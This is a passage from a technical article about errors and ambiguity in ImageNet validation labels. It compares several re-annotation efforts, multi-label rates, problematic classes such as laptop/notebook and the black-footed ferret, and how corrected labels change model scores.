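According to Recht and colleagues, the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, where people write their own titles and tags. The owner of a Lhasa apso usually knows the breed, so a label that came from the owner's caption may be more reliable than the opinion of nine strangers.

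### Disagreement about the main object

A single label would be easier to defend if it always named the main thing in the picture. Of the 2,156 multi-object images, there were 650 on which most workers chose a main object other than the original label. Photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, are an example, because workers often considered the military uniform the main object. (Models often predict "pickelhaube" anyway, which may be a sign of labelling bias.)

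These 650 labels aren't necessarily errors, since the helmet is in the picture. Volkov and colleagues also doubt that always labelling the dominant object would solve the problem, because dominance is subjective and many images have several similarly prominent objects.

Across all the images, the workers' main label matched the original only about 80% of the time, even though the original was always one of the few options. The 650 multi-object images account for about a third of the mismatches. Nearly all the rest are 1,327 images for which the workers' answers yielded a single label other than the original. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what to call one object, which is where untrained workers are least reliable.

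### What untrained workers cannot settle

Volkov and colleagues' re-annotation makes it possible to check those 1,327 images. Their annotators were not experts either, but they had training and studied photographs from a whole group of related classes before labelling anything.

| Model | Accuracy by the untrained workers' labels | Accuracy by the trained annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 16% | 77% |
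| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 58% |

EVA-02 might score well simply because it learned from ImageNet's own labels, which the trained annotators often restored. That doesn't explain as well why the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, also doubles. The trained annotators could accept several labels per image and saw suggestions from other models, both of which may have raised the scores. Even so, gaps this large suggest that many of the untrained workers' "corrections" were mistakes, so the 80% match is a poor estimate of how many original labels are right.

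People who can't tell two species apart will tend to make the same mistake, so more votes would not fix it. Volkov and colleagues cite evidence that, for fine distinctions, one expert's label is better than the average of ten from a crowd. Kisel and colleagues left most wild animals out of their relabelling because non-experts find them so hard to label.

Selection frequency also varies with the choice of workers. Recht and colleagues measured an average of 71% for the original validation labels. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) used the same task with stricter screening and 40 workers per image, and reported 85%. The measure is therefore safer for comparing labels within one study than for judging their quality in absolute terms.

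Tsipras and colleagues found that workers accepted the predictions of the best models, which had a top-1 accuracy of about 84%, almost as often as the original labels. This means that the models' answers looked reasonable to ordinary people even when ImageNet counted them as wrong. It also means that such workers can no longer easily tell whether a further gain in top-1 accuracy comes from better recognition or from a closer fit to ImageNet's labels.

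## Re-annotations of the validation set

Multi-label accuracy needs a list of valid labels for every image, and quick votes by untrained workers are a poor way to get one. Between 2020 and 2026, four research groups relabeled all or part of the validation set more carefully. They all found many multi-object images and many wrong original labels. The share of images with several valid labels ranges from 11% to over 33%, and published error rates for the original labels range from under 6% to about 20%. Most of this variation arises because the groups counted different things.

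### ReaL: a shortlist for each image

No one can keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a photograph, so Beyer and colleagues gave their raters a shortlist for each image. Using 19 models, they listed the original label, each model's top prediction, and any other class that a model scored highly relative to its scores across the whole validation set. The lists had about 13 classes per image, which was too many.

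To shorten the lists, five computer vision experts labelled 256 images, and the team tested every combination of the 19 models against the experts' answers. Lists from six models still covered 97.1% of the labels the experts accepted, with an average of 7.4 classes per image. The six ranged from the old VGG-16 to BiT-L, one of the most accurate models of 2020. Only 28.3% of the candidate labels were correct, but the raters' task was to sort the correct ones from the rest.

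The team kept the original label without human review for the 25,111 images where all the models agreed with it. Paid crowdsourcing raters judged the other 24,889. Each rater saw one image with up to eight candidate classes together, and answered "yes" or "no" for each class if at least 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. The team split longer lists into groups of related classes, which made 37,988 tasks, and five raters did each task. The raters could compare classes such as "quill" and "feather boa" before accepting either, which ImageNet's original workers could not do.

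Five raters often disagree, and some are more careful than others. A simple majority vote matched the experts poorly in one respect: 90.8% of the labels it accepted were right, but it missed 28% of the labels that the experts had accepted. The team did better with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates how reliable each rater is. It starts from a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and uses that guess to estimate how often each rater errs. It then works out the answers again, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle. If $\pi$ is the share of candidate labels that are right and $a_r$ is rater *r*'s answer, the odds that a label belongs to the image are

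$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\prod_{r}\frac{P(a_r \mid \text{present})}{P(a_r \mid \text{absent})}$$

Suppose three generous raters each accept 95% of the labels that are present and half of those that are absent, while two careful raters each accept 90% of the labels that are present and 5% of those that are absent. If the three generous raters accept a label and the two careful ones reject it, the majority favours the label, but with $\pi = 0.283$ the formula gives a probability of about 3% that it is right.

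The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which isn't true if all five confuse the same two terriers. Beyer's team knew its raters were weak on animals, so when an image's original label was an animal, the team counted that label as a sixth rater's answer. The team reasoned that many original labels came from websites whose authors knew the species.

The re-annotation produced 57,553 labels on 46,837 images. Of these images, 7,443 have more than one label, averaging about 2.4 each. The remaining 3,163 validation images have no labels because the raters' answers did not support any candidate strongly enough. These images may still show an ImageNet class.

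ReaL is therefore less independent of the original labels than it may seem. Half of its images kept their original label without human review, and for animal images the original label was counted as a vote. When six models all label a photograph "desk", it very probably shows a desk, but it may also show a monitor, and missing such objects makes ReaL's count of multi-label images too low. The models were also all trained on ImageNet's labels, so they could agree on a wrong label if the training labels contain the same mistake, and ReaL would then leave it in place.

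### Researchers who judged every guess

Shankar and colleagues collected the top predictions of 72 models, published from 2012 to 2018, on 20,000 validation images and 20,683 images from ImageNetV2. This gave 182,597 distinct predictions, or about 4.5 per image. Over three months, three of the researchers marked every one as correct or incorrect.

The researchers accepted extra labels for second objects, for unclear photographs such as the one of the shoreline, and for classes that overlap. For instance, ImageNet has a class "tusker" for any animal with visible tusks, so an African elephant with tusks has two valid labels. They found that 18.2% of the validation images had several valid labels, and those images had 2.3 labels on average.

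These reviewers were better prepared than crowd workers. They researched the differences between classes at length, the team wrote a 400-page labelling guide, and a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience helped with the hardest of the 118 dog breeds. Someone also looked at every guess the 72 models made, so the labels are complete for judging those models. They are not complete for any other model, because a newer one may name an object that is plainly in the picture but that none of the 72 guessed first, and no one has judged that answer.

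A later check suggests how much the first round missed. The team trained five people to take the ImageNet test themselves, and all five then reviewed the labels of the 2,000 test images again, half of them from ImageNetV2. They left 1,320 images unchanged and changed about a third, adding labels to 531 and modifying the labels of 239 (some images had both kinds of change). Many of the added labels were probably classes that the human test-takers had named and no model had. The team attributed the modifications to what the labellers had since learned about similar classes. The other 38,000 or so images did not get this second review, and there is no obvious reason why their labels would be better.

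### An audit that starts from suspicion

Checking 50,000 images by hand takes a lot of work, so Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which ones to check. Their method, confident learning, compares each label with the probabilities that a trained model gives to all the classes. These probabilities are hard to compare across classes because a model tends to give higher ones to some classes than to others. For example, a probability of 0.5 may be high for a breed of terrier but low for a school bus.

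Confident learning therefore gives each class its own threshold. Let $X_j$ be the set of images labelled *j*, and $p_j(x)$ the probability that the model gives class *j* for image *x*. The threshold is the model's average confidence in *j* on those images:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} p_j(x)$$

If an image $x$ labelled *i* has $p_j(x) \ge t_j$, the method counts it as probably belonging to class *j*. If it meets several thresholds, the method chooses the most probable of those classes. For example, if the model's average confidence on images labelled "school bus" is 0.7, the threshold for that class is 0.7. A photograph labelled "passenger car" to which the model assigns a school bus probability of 0.9 therefore counts as a probable school bus.

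These counts form a table with the recorded labels as rows and the probable classes as columns. After rescaling the rows to match the number of images in each class, let $Q_{ij}$ be the share of all images in row *i* and column *j*. The estimated share of wrong labels is everything off the diagonal:

$$\rho = 1 - \sum_i Q_{ii}$$

Finally, the method ranks the images by how far the probability of the recorded label falls below that of the most probable other label, and flags the $\rho N$ images with the largest gaps. With ResNet-50 as the model, it flagged 5,440 validation images, or 10.9%.

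Five Mechanical Turk workers then compared each flagged image with typical examples of the original class and of the class the model preferred, and said whether it showed the first class, the second, both or neither. Later, the three authors and an experienced data labeller examined a smaller sample as expert reviewers. This sample contained one flagged image from each class that had any, and one unflagged image from every class. The expert reviewers spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' 5 seconds, and discussed every case on which they disagreed.

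| Verdict | Workers, flagged images | Experts, flagged images | Experts, unflagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label only | 2,524 | 548 | 840 |
| Model's label only | 1,428 | 165 | 32 |
| Both | 597 | 122 | 91 |
| Neither | 293 | 99 | 37 |
| No majority | 598 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5,440 | 934 | 1,000 |

Two error rates come from this paper. For the lower one, 5.83%, the 2,916 flagged images on which the workers did not settle on the original label alone are divided by all 50,000. This counts every unflagged image as correct, but the expert review found problems with 16% of them. Since 89% of all images are unflagged, that adds about 14 percentage points and brings the total to about 20%. Kisel and colleagues quote this higher figure as the validation set's label error rate.

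Neither figure is the share of original labels that are wrong, because both include images in the "both" row. On those images the original label is right and only incomplete. Leaving them out, the experts rejected the original label on 69 of the 1,000 unflagged images and 264 of the 934 flagged ones. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

$$0.891 \times 6.9\% + 0.109 \times 28.3\% \approx 9.2\%$$

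with a margin of about 1.4 points either way from sampling. So the paper's own data suggest that roughly 9% of the original labels are wrong. About two-thirds of these are on images that the algorithm did not flag. Flagged images are much more likely to have a wrong label, but there are eight times as many unflagged ones.

This also casts doubt on ReaL's shortcut, because a label could be wrong even when ResNet-50 did not flag it. Agreement among several models is a stricter test, so the images ReaL's annotators did not see should contain fewer errors than Northcutt's unflagged ones, but probably still contain some.

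The workers' verdicts also have a weakness, because people choosing between two labels can be tempted to pick the better one even when both are wrong. On the 934 flagged images that both groups judged, workers chose the model's label 205 times and the experts 165 times, while the experts chose "neither" almost twice as often as the workers. For one photograph originally labeled "tick", the workers chose the model's label, "scorpion", but the animal is a camel spider, which is neither.

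### Seven trained annotators in Prague

The Visual Recognition Group at the Czech Technical University began by relabelling part of the validation set. In March 2026, Kisel and colleagues published results on the new labels for 625 classes (31,250 images), which include the dog breeds but little other wildlife. They trained the annotators to recognise ImageNet's known problems and asked them to mark every object from any of the 1,000 classes. The annotators saw a model's 20 best guesses for each image as a reminder of possible labels.

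The annotators gave several labels to 11,834 images (37.9%) and found no valid class in 1,345 (4.3%). For another 2,972 images, they rejected the original label but found at least one valid class.

Those 2,972 images were the ones on which the annotators had overruled ImageNet, so the group checked them a second time. For each image, an annotator saw four answers in random order with no indication of where they came from: the original label, the first-pass labels, and the predictions of GPT-4o (a multimodal language model) and SigLIP 2 (a vision-language model). On about half of the images, some 1,500, GPT-4o had given a usable answer that disagreed with the first-pass labels. The annotators sided with GPT-4o or added its answer to their own in about half of these disputes:

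| | First pass gave one label | First pass gave several |
|---|---|---|
| Images reviewed | 1,894 | 1,078 |
| Share on which GPT-4o disagreed | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Disputes in which annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Disputes in which the first-pass labels were entirely wrong | 50.6% | 8.7% |

By the annotators' own later judgement, about 500 of their 1,894 single-label corrections, more than a quarter, had been completely wrong, even though they were trained and had tried to be careful. These were the hardest images in the set, so the error rate is weak evidence about the other 90%, but the number of original labels counted as wrong depends on them. GPT-4o could not replace the annotators, who rejected its answer in most of the remaining disputes.

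The group then covered all 1,000 classes in ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues described in August 2026. The seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, included geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and car buffs, and where possible each got classes they already knew something about. The team sorted the classes into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven per group. Occasionally, the team gave several annotators the same images without telling them and compared their answers.

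An annotator drew a box around each object and gave the box one or more labels. The annotator could use or ignore up to five boxes from a detection model and 20 classes, with example photographs, from a vision-language model. Annotators in doubt could choose "not sure", which sent the image to a later review. For difficult species, they consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs. The team traced the photograph of the sidewinder, which is labeled a Saharan horned viper in ImageNet, to a wildlife biologist in Utah and so confirmed the species.

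The team planned to write the guidelines before labelling the images, but the annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines did not cover, such as whether to label a toy gun as a gun or a reflection of a face as a face. The biggest change concerned small objects. At first, the annotators labelled everything they could find. In a photograph of a hot-air balloon, that included a minivan and its wheel, which were a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings. The labels depended on how hard each person looked, so the team changed the rule to label only objects that stand out on first viewing.

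ReImageNet assigns several labels to 33.3% of the images and none to 3.8%. About half of the multi-label images have exactly two labels, and 970 have six or more. The original label is wrong for 12% of the images. Of these, 2,763 have one other valid class, 1,387 have several, and the rest have none.

### Why the multi-label rates differ

Volkov and colleagues compare their multi-label rate with four earlier ones, including one from the crowd experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, whose data are public as MadryLab's *Fine-grained annotations for the ImageNet validation set*. Readers can also use the image counts in the comparison to calculate how often each re-annotation does not list the original label as valid, counting images with no valid label at all.

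| Re-annotation | Who judged | Validation images | Several valid labels | Original label not valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | Crowd workers | 5,440 (flagged only) | 11.0% | 42.1% |
| ReaL | Crowd raters, for half the images | 50,000 | 14.9% | 15.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | Three researchers | 20,000 | 18.3% | 4.5% |
| MadryLab | Crowd workers | 10,000 | 21.6% | 18.0% |
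| ReImageNet | Seven trained annotators | 50,000 | 33.3% | 12.1% |

The 11.0% is not comparable with the other figures. It is 597 of the 5,440 images that an algorithm flagged as suspicious, and the workers could only say whether one particular second class was present. Those 597 images are 1.2% of the whole validation set. The expert review, which included unflagged images, implies about 9.5%, but it also allowed only one possible second label per image.

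ReaL's share of images with several labels, 14.9%, is low mainly because half of the images were never shown to raters and automatically received one label. Among the images raters saw, Beyer and colleagues put the share at about 29%, not far below ReImageNet's 33.3%. However, these were images on which models had disagreed, and they probably show more objects than average.

The biggest remaining difference is in which labels annotators could add. Shankar's reviewers could accept an object only if it was the top prediction of at least one of 72 models, and a small mug on a crowded desk may never be a top prediction. Tsipras's workers chose from the top five predictions of ten models, which include more background objects. ReImageNet's annotators could label any object in the 1,000 classes, and began by labelling every one they found. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high rate to this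 exhaustive start. The rule about first viewing came later, so some of the 33.3% may reflect objects that the final guidelines would exclude.

The rate also depends on the choice of classes. It was 37.9% for the 625-class set, higher than for all 1,000 classes. If the two Czech re-annotations agree on the images they share, the rate for the remaining 18,750 images is only about 26%. Most of these images show wildlife, and a photograph of a bird, for example, often contains nothing else on the class list.

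The gap between ReImageNet and the earlier figures would be even wider if all the groups had handled synonyms in the same way. Shankar's reviewers and ReaL's raters could accept both "laptop" and "notebook" for one computer, which makes the image multi-label. ReImageNet's Czech annotators picked one of the two names, and the team treats the pair as interchangeable when it scores a model.

None of these rates is the single true one, because the number of objects in a photograph depends on how small an object can be and still count. For scoring a model, the list of labels should include everything the model might reasonably name, so the higher rates are probably closer to what is needed.

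### Whose corrections hold up

The figures in the last column of the table depend more on who did the judging. The crowd-based re-annotations, ReaL and MadryLab's, have the highest rejection rates for the original label, at 15% and 18%. Shankar's reviewers, who knew ImageNet's classes far better, rejected it on only 4.5% of images. They may have been too lenient, since they accepted either label when a photograph was unclear and were judging labels that had already been proposed. ReImageNet's 12.1% and the 9% from Northcutt's expert review lie between these extremes, so the true figure is unlikely to be as low as 5% or as high as 20%.

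Volkov and colleagues also scored the same models on both the older labels and their own, which gives a rough test of individual corrections. ReaL replaces the original label with a single different one on 3,583 images. The predictions of GPT-5.4, which is unlikely to have learned labeling patterns from ImageNet's training labels, match ReaL on 38% of these images and ReImageNet on 58%. Shankar's reviewers made the same kind of correction on 388 images, where GPT-5.4 matches their labels and ReImageNet's about equally often, at 64% and 62%. The experts' corrections in Shankar's set appear to have held up much better on re-examination than the crowd's in ReaL.

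This fits what Beyer and colleagues concluded about their own raters. They judged ReaL clearly better than the original labels for most classes, but only about as good for fine-grained ones such as similar species. They had added an extra vote for the original label to help with these classes, but it could only move the result towards the label ImageNet already had.

ReImageNet has not solved this problem either. Its annotators were not species experts, and Volkov and colleagues list wildlife among its limitations. *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K*, the project page of the Visual Recognition Group at CTU Prague, credits one wildlife expert alongside the seven annotators, but the expert relabelling the group used as a check covers only four classes from the weasel family. All the annotators worked from the same table of definitions, so one wrong definition would affect every image of that class.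 They came from four European countries and had to look up some of the clothing and customs in the pictures.

### Suggestions from the models under test

All of these projects used models to suggest labels. Without suggestions, annotators overlook objects and forget that some classes exist. But annotators are more likely to choose a label if it is suggested, so a model has an advantage if its own answers were among the suggestions.

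In ReaL, BiT-L's first guess was on the list of candidate labels for every image that raters judged, so BiT-L, unlike a model outside the final six, could never lose a point for giving an answer that was not listed. The lists covered 97.1% of the experts' labels on the 256 test images, so the effect was probably small for the models of 2020. It could be larger for multimodal language models, which were trained on other data and may recognize other things in the images.

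Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions may have influenced their annotators, even though the tool did not name the models behind them. After the experience with GPT-4o, they began a second phase in which annotators review the finished images again using the final guidelines. The suggestions now come from the multimodal language models in the 625-class study, including Qwen3-VL, which the team also scores on ReImageNet. If annotators saw Qwen3-VL's answers and favoured them, its score will be somewhat too high. The disputes over GPT-4o suggest that annotators do not simply accept suggestions, because they rejected its answer about half the time. However, the disputes do not show how many of the accepted answers were right.

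The second phase was still under way in August 2026, and the team expected only minor refinements. A May 2026 version of the *ReImageNet* dataset card lists 32.7% of images with several labels and 4.7% with none, compared with 33.3% and 3.8% in August. The number of images without a valid class thus fell by roughly 450, nearly a fifth, in about three months. That is only 0.9% of the validation set and hardly affects the overall picture, but it is larger than the gap between many pairs of leading models, so anyone comparing models on these labels should report which version they used.

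All of this human effort went into the 50,000 validation images. The 1.28 million training images are too many to label this way, and Volkov and colleagues make no claims about them. Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026), in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, propose an automated method for giving each training image several labels. Until such labels are widely used, researchers will still train most supervised models on the original ones, even when they test the models on corrected labels.

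## Classes that overlap, are misnamed or need an expert

An annotator can replace a wrong label only if one of the 1,000 classes is correct, and can choose between two classes only if they mean different things. Some ImageNet classes meet neither condition. Kisel and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases among classes on which a strong classifier made many errors. They clustered these classes, reviewed the clusters by hand and found 151 problematic classes in 48 groups.

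They then tested OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Its top-1 accuracy was 73.5% on validation images from the problematic classes and 86.6% on the rest. If it had scored 86.6% on both, its overall accuracy would have been two points higher. Some of that gap comes from how the team chose the classes, since a class that is hard for one model is often hard for another for reasons other than faults in the class. The faults therefore probably lowered OpenCLIP's overall accuracy by less than two points.

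### Two names for one thing

ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but the images collected for both classes show sunglasses. Other pairs of classes have different definitions but are hard to tell apart in photographs. Tsipras and colleagues show a picture labeled "projectile" that fits "missile" well, and one labeled "church" that could be a monastery.

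Laptops and notebooks are the best-documented pair. Kisel's team ran OpenCLIP on the training images of both classes:

| Original label | OpenCLIP answers "laptop" | OpenCLIP answers "notebook" | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 35.8% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Notebook | 17.2% | 65.8% | 17.0% |

When OpenCLIP chose one of the two names, it matched the label about 62% of the time. A coin would manage 50%.

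Supervised models have the same trouble, even though they train on the labels. Tsipras and colleagues identified pairs of classes for which workers often accepted both names. On some of these pairs, even the best models had an accuracy below 40%, and no model they examined did much better than chance at choosing between the two classes. Accuracy can fall below 50% because some guesses go to a third class. The models ranged from AlexNet, with an overall top-1 accuracy of 57%, to EfficientNet-B7, with 85%, so years of gains in overall accuracy had barely helped with these pairs.

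There may be nothing left to learn about such pairs. Suppose that classes *A* and *B* have equally many test images, and let $P_A(x)$ and $P_B(x)$ be the probabilities that an image from each class looks like *x*. The best possible classifier picks the likelier class for every *x*, and its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\big(P_A(x), P_B(x)\big) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_x \big|P_A(x) - P_B(x)\big|$$

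If the two searches returned the same mix of photographs, the last sum is zero and the limit is 50%, which a better design or more training data can't raise. A model can beat 50% on the 100 validation images of the two classes only by luck. Guessing gets at least 60 of the 100 right about once in 35 attempts, so a researcher who tries many models and keeps the best scorer will see an apparent improvement. It comes from fitting the test set and would vanish on new images.

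Tsipras and colleagues raise this only as a question. They suspect that the searches mixed up the images of the two classes, but they did not measure how completely. If the mixes differ a little, for example because more of the "notebook" photographs come from shops, a model can learn this labelling bias from the training images and beat 50% without fitting to the test set or learning anything about computers.

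Each such pair makes up 0.2% of the validation set, so a model that has to guess between the two names loses about 0.1 points of accuracy. With ten such pairs, it would lose a full point. The loss is about the same for every model that guesses, so it affects scores more than rankings.

### A class inside another class

Some ImageNet classes overlap. An African elephant, Indian elephant or warthog with tusks is also a "tusker", and a bathtub is also a "tub". A meerkat is a kind of mongoose, as *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) points out, but ImageNet has separate classes for the two. The organisers' rule against one class containing another worked only where WordNet's tree records the relationship.

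Top-1 accuracy is especially unfair when classes overlap, because it may penalize a model for being more precise than the label. For example, if a photograph of an African elephant was labeled "tusker" because a search for that word found it, the prediction "African elephant" counts as wrong.

Nested classes are easier to fix than synonymous ones. Volkov and colleagues told their annotators to choose the most specific class that applied, and the broader class was then added automatically. This works well for agarics, which are all mushrooms, but less well for elephants, because the broader class is "tusker" and not every elephant has tusks.

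### Names that do not describe the images

WordNet defines a "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat. In everyday English the name also covers some small wild cats of Central and South America, and the ImageNet class contains those too, along with many tigers. OpenCLIP classified 57% of the training images in this class as tabby cats, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats. Kisel and colleagues treat the 24% as an estimate of the share that are tigers. That seems fair, because OpenCLIP correctly classified 99% of the images in the "tiger" class and classified no tabbies as tigers.

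Misleading names don't affect all models equally. A supervised model never reads them and can learn from its training images that "tiger cat" covers tabbies, wild cats and the occasional tiger. A vision-language model has only the name to go on. Kisel's team compared OpenCLIP's accuracy on single classes under different names, some written by OpenAI for CLIP and some by the team itself:

| Earlier name | Accuracy | Later name | Accuracy |
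|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% |
| bluetick | 0% | Bluetick Coonhound | 78% |
| rock beauty, Holocanthus tricolor | 22% | rock beauty fish | 96% |
| coffeemaker | 48% | coffeepot | 84% |
| canoe | 48% | kayak | 100% |

Only the class names changed; the model, OpenCLIP, and the photographs stayed the same. "Sorrel" can mean a colour of horse but more often means a plant, and the original name did not specify which. Renaming the coffeemaker class also raised accuracy on "espresso machine", whose own name did not change, from 50% to 72%.

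A comparison between a supervised model and a vision-language model therefore depends partly on how the class names are worded. Better names remove an unfair handicap for the vision-language model, but they can also give it an unfair advantage. Kisel and colleagues found better class names by trial and error, and a name adjusted until it suits the validation images contains information about the test.

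### Training on canoes and testing on kayaks

The training images for the "canoe" class are mostly of canoes, with many kayaks and some other boats, but all 50 validation images are of kayaks. ImageNet has no kayak class, so "canoe" may be the best available label, but the class doesn't test whether a model can recognise a canoe. Renaming the class "kayak" gives OpenCLIP a perfect score on it, but that name is wrong for most of the training images.

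The organisers collected the validation images later than the training images, and repeating a search may not return the same kind of images. Of the 50 validation images of a "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. The building also appears many times in the training images, but among a much wider range of planetariums. A model that could recognise only this planetarium would score 68% on the class.

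Volkov and colleagues based their revised definitions on the validation images and acknowledge that the definitions may not fit the training set. A corrected definition can therefore differ from what a supervised model was trained to recognize.

### What wildlife experts found

Wild animals account for 269 of the 1,000 classes, and the re-annotation teams have mostly lacked the expertise to check them. Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 reviewers, all with at least graduate-level training in the relevant animals except one, a zookeeper specialising in primates. The reviewers checked all 13,450 validation images of wild animals, at a cost of nearly $10,000.

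The experts first judged whether each class name clearly defined a species or group of species, and whether the class overlapped with another. They found 11.5% of the classes unclear and 11.9% overlapping. Then they judged whether each photograph showed the animal on its label. One to three experts worked independently on each group of animals, and the majority decided. Ties counted in the label's favour, so where there were two experts, both had to reject a label for it to count as wrong. If anything, this makes the error rates too low.

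They found 12.3% of the labels wrong, almost the same as ReImageNet's rate for the whole validation set. The errors were very uneven, from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In 16 classes at least half the images were wrong. Some of the mistakes are easy to explain once one sees what the photographs show:

| Class | Labels wrong | What many of the wrong images show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets |
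| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (*Carduelis carduelis*) | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane (the bird) | 22% | Herons and egrets |

The kit fox is a species, but "kit" can also mean any young fox. Some of the beetles on leaves are ladybirds, which have their own ImageNet class. Mix-ups like these are systematic, so supervised models could learn them if they also occur in the training images.

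Kisel and colleagues hired their own expert for four classes in the weasel family. The expert confirmed 68% of the labels for mink, 44% for weasels, 32% for polecats and 2% for black-footed ferrets. The figure for black-footed ferrets, one photograph out of 50, agrees with Luccioni and Rolnick's result. The two studies agree less well on polecats. Kisel's expert did not confirm 68% of the polecat labels, but the class is missing from Luccioni and Rolnick's list of the ten worst, all of which have error rates of 60% or more. Some of the difference may arise because Kisel's expert did not count ambiguous photographs as correct. Domestic ferrets and polecats are also hard to tell apart, even for specialists, because they interbreed.

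Even when its labels are correct, a class can test less than its name suggests. All the "jay" images show jays, but 62% are of the blue jay, one of 49 species. In five fish classes, 62% of the images include a person, often holding up the catch.

An older, widely cited estimate for birds has a weaker basis. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, reported that at least 4% of images in ImageNet and in CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 kinds of bird, had wrong labels. Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology checked all of CUB-200-2011 and found 4.4% wrong. For ImageNet, the paper gives only error counts for nine of the 59 bird classes, all from the training images, and the team's general impression that the error rate was probably at least as high. The nine classes had 633 errors in 11,692 images, or 5.4%,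 but 260 of those errors were in the class "kite", and without it the rate is 3.6%. Luccioni and Rolnick's 7% is the better figure for the validation set because it covers every wild bird class.

### Why dogs may be different

Shankar and colleagues consider ImageNet's dog labels high quality because they come from Flickr descriptions, often written by the dog's owner. Van Horn's team found some evidence that captions are more reliable than crowd workers. When experts checked Flickr search results for 40 bird species, 81% were right. Mechanical Turk workers choosing among 37 kinds of sparrow, with example pictures, were wrong more than 30% of the time even when the team pooled ten answers per photograph.

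The argument from owners' captions is plausible, but it doesn't provide a measured error rate. Luccioni and Rolnick left out domestic breeds, so their experts did not test the argument. Shankar and colleagues themselves note that some of the dogs may be crosses, which no one can assign to a breed from a picture.

An accurate caption also helps only if its words have the same meaning in ImageNet. Owners who called their domestic ferrets "ferrets" were presumably right, but the label was wrong because WordNet lists "ferret" as a synonym for the black-footed ferret, an endangered wild species. Likewise, an American can correctly call a garden bird a goldfinch even though ImageNet's "goldfinch" class is the European species. Breed names are probably safer because kennel clubs standardise them, though ImageNet has both a "Staffordshire bull terrier" and an "American Staffordshire terrier".

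### Repairing the class list

The simplest remedy for synonymous classes is to merge them. "Laptop" and "notebook" would become one class with 2,600 training images. A milder remedy keeps both classes but accepts either answer, as Kisel and colleagues do in their 2026 study of multimodal language models. They apply this rule to both the original and the new labels, so that its effect on scores isn't mistaken for an effect of relabelling. Their scores on the original labels are therefore not quite ordinary top-1 accuracy.

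Accepting equivalent labels can also hide real differences. Volkov and colleagues count "shore" and "lakeside" as near-synonyms. Accepting either label makes sense for a photograph that shows only a strip of water, but if both are accepted for every shore, the test no longer measures whether a model can tell a lake from the sea.

Misnamed classes need a new name or definition. Volkov's team preferred to change the name and keep the photographs. For instance, WordNet's "ear" means the spike of a cereal plant, but the overwhelming majority of the images show corn. Renaming doesn't work for the black-footed ferret. The name "domestic ferret" would fit 80% of the images, but the class would no longer represent the intended species. Keeping the current name would leave one usable photograph. Luccioni and Rolnick point out that the true species in many of the mislabelled wildlife images isn't on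 the class list, so relabelling can't fix them and someone would have to collect replacements.

All these repairs make new scores incomparable with the published ones. Researchers who change only the scoring can partly fix this by rescoring the old models that are still available, but new training images or new classes would require retraining the old models.

Careful annotators also disagree about where each class ends. Kisel and colleagues found that more than one project had re-annotated about 57% of the validation images, but that the projects' labels were identical for only 33% of the validation set. They attributed this to differences in the projects' methods and interpretations of the class definitions. The word "weasel", for example, refers to a few small species in British English but can also include minks, polecats and ferrets in American English.

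One of Luccioni and Rolnick's experts at first accepted only true crickets, a single family of insects, as examples of the class "cricket". But the word can also cover nearly every relative that isn't a grasshopper, including katydids, which people in Britain call bush-crickets. The expert concluded that calling a katydid a cricket "isn't necessarily incorrect" and depends on how broadly one defines the word.

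## Rescoring the same models with corrected labels

Careful annotators still disagree about many images, but their labels are good enough to test how much the original labels distort comparisons between models. The test takes little work because researchers can score a model's existing predictions against the new labels. Since the predictions stay the same, any change in the score comes from the labels or from leaving out images that have no valid class.

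### Older models keep their order

Shankar and colleagues scored the predictions of 72 models, published from 2012 to 2018, against both the original labels and their own multi-label annotations. Multi-label accuracy was higher than top-1 accuracy for every model, by a median of 8.9 points. Top-5 accuracy was too high by a median of 7.4 points. But top-1 and multi-label accuracy were almost linearly related and few models changed rank, so top-1 accuracy ranked these models well even though it was a poor measure of how often each one was right.

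Other groups of models show much the same thing. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports a consistent positive relationship between top-1 and ReaL accuracy for 57 models. Beyer and colleagues list both scores for 29 single models. Of the 406 possible pairs, only two change order under the ReaL labels, and the original scores in both pairs were close. For example, ResNet-50 overtakes SimCLR, which had led it by 0.46 points.

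### Gains that shrink at the top

Beyer's team was more interested in the size of the gains than in how the models ranked. They split their models into a weaker and a stronger half by top-1 accuracy and fitted a line to each. An extra point of top-1 accuracy corresponded to 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy in the weaker half, but only 0.51 points in the stronger half.

Lost credit *L* and false credit *F* help explain what a slope of 0.51 means. Multi-label accuracy *M* equals $T + L - F$, where *T* is top-1 accuracy, so for a change in *T*

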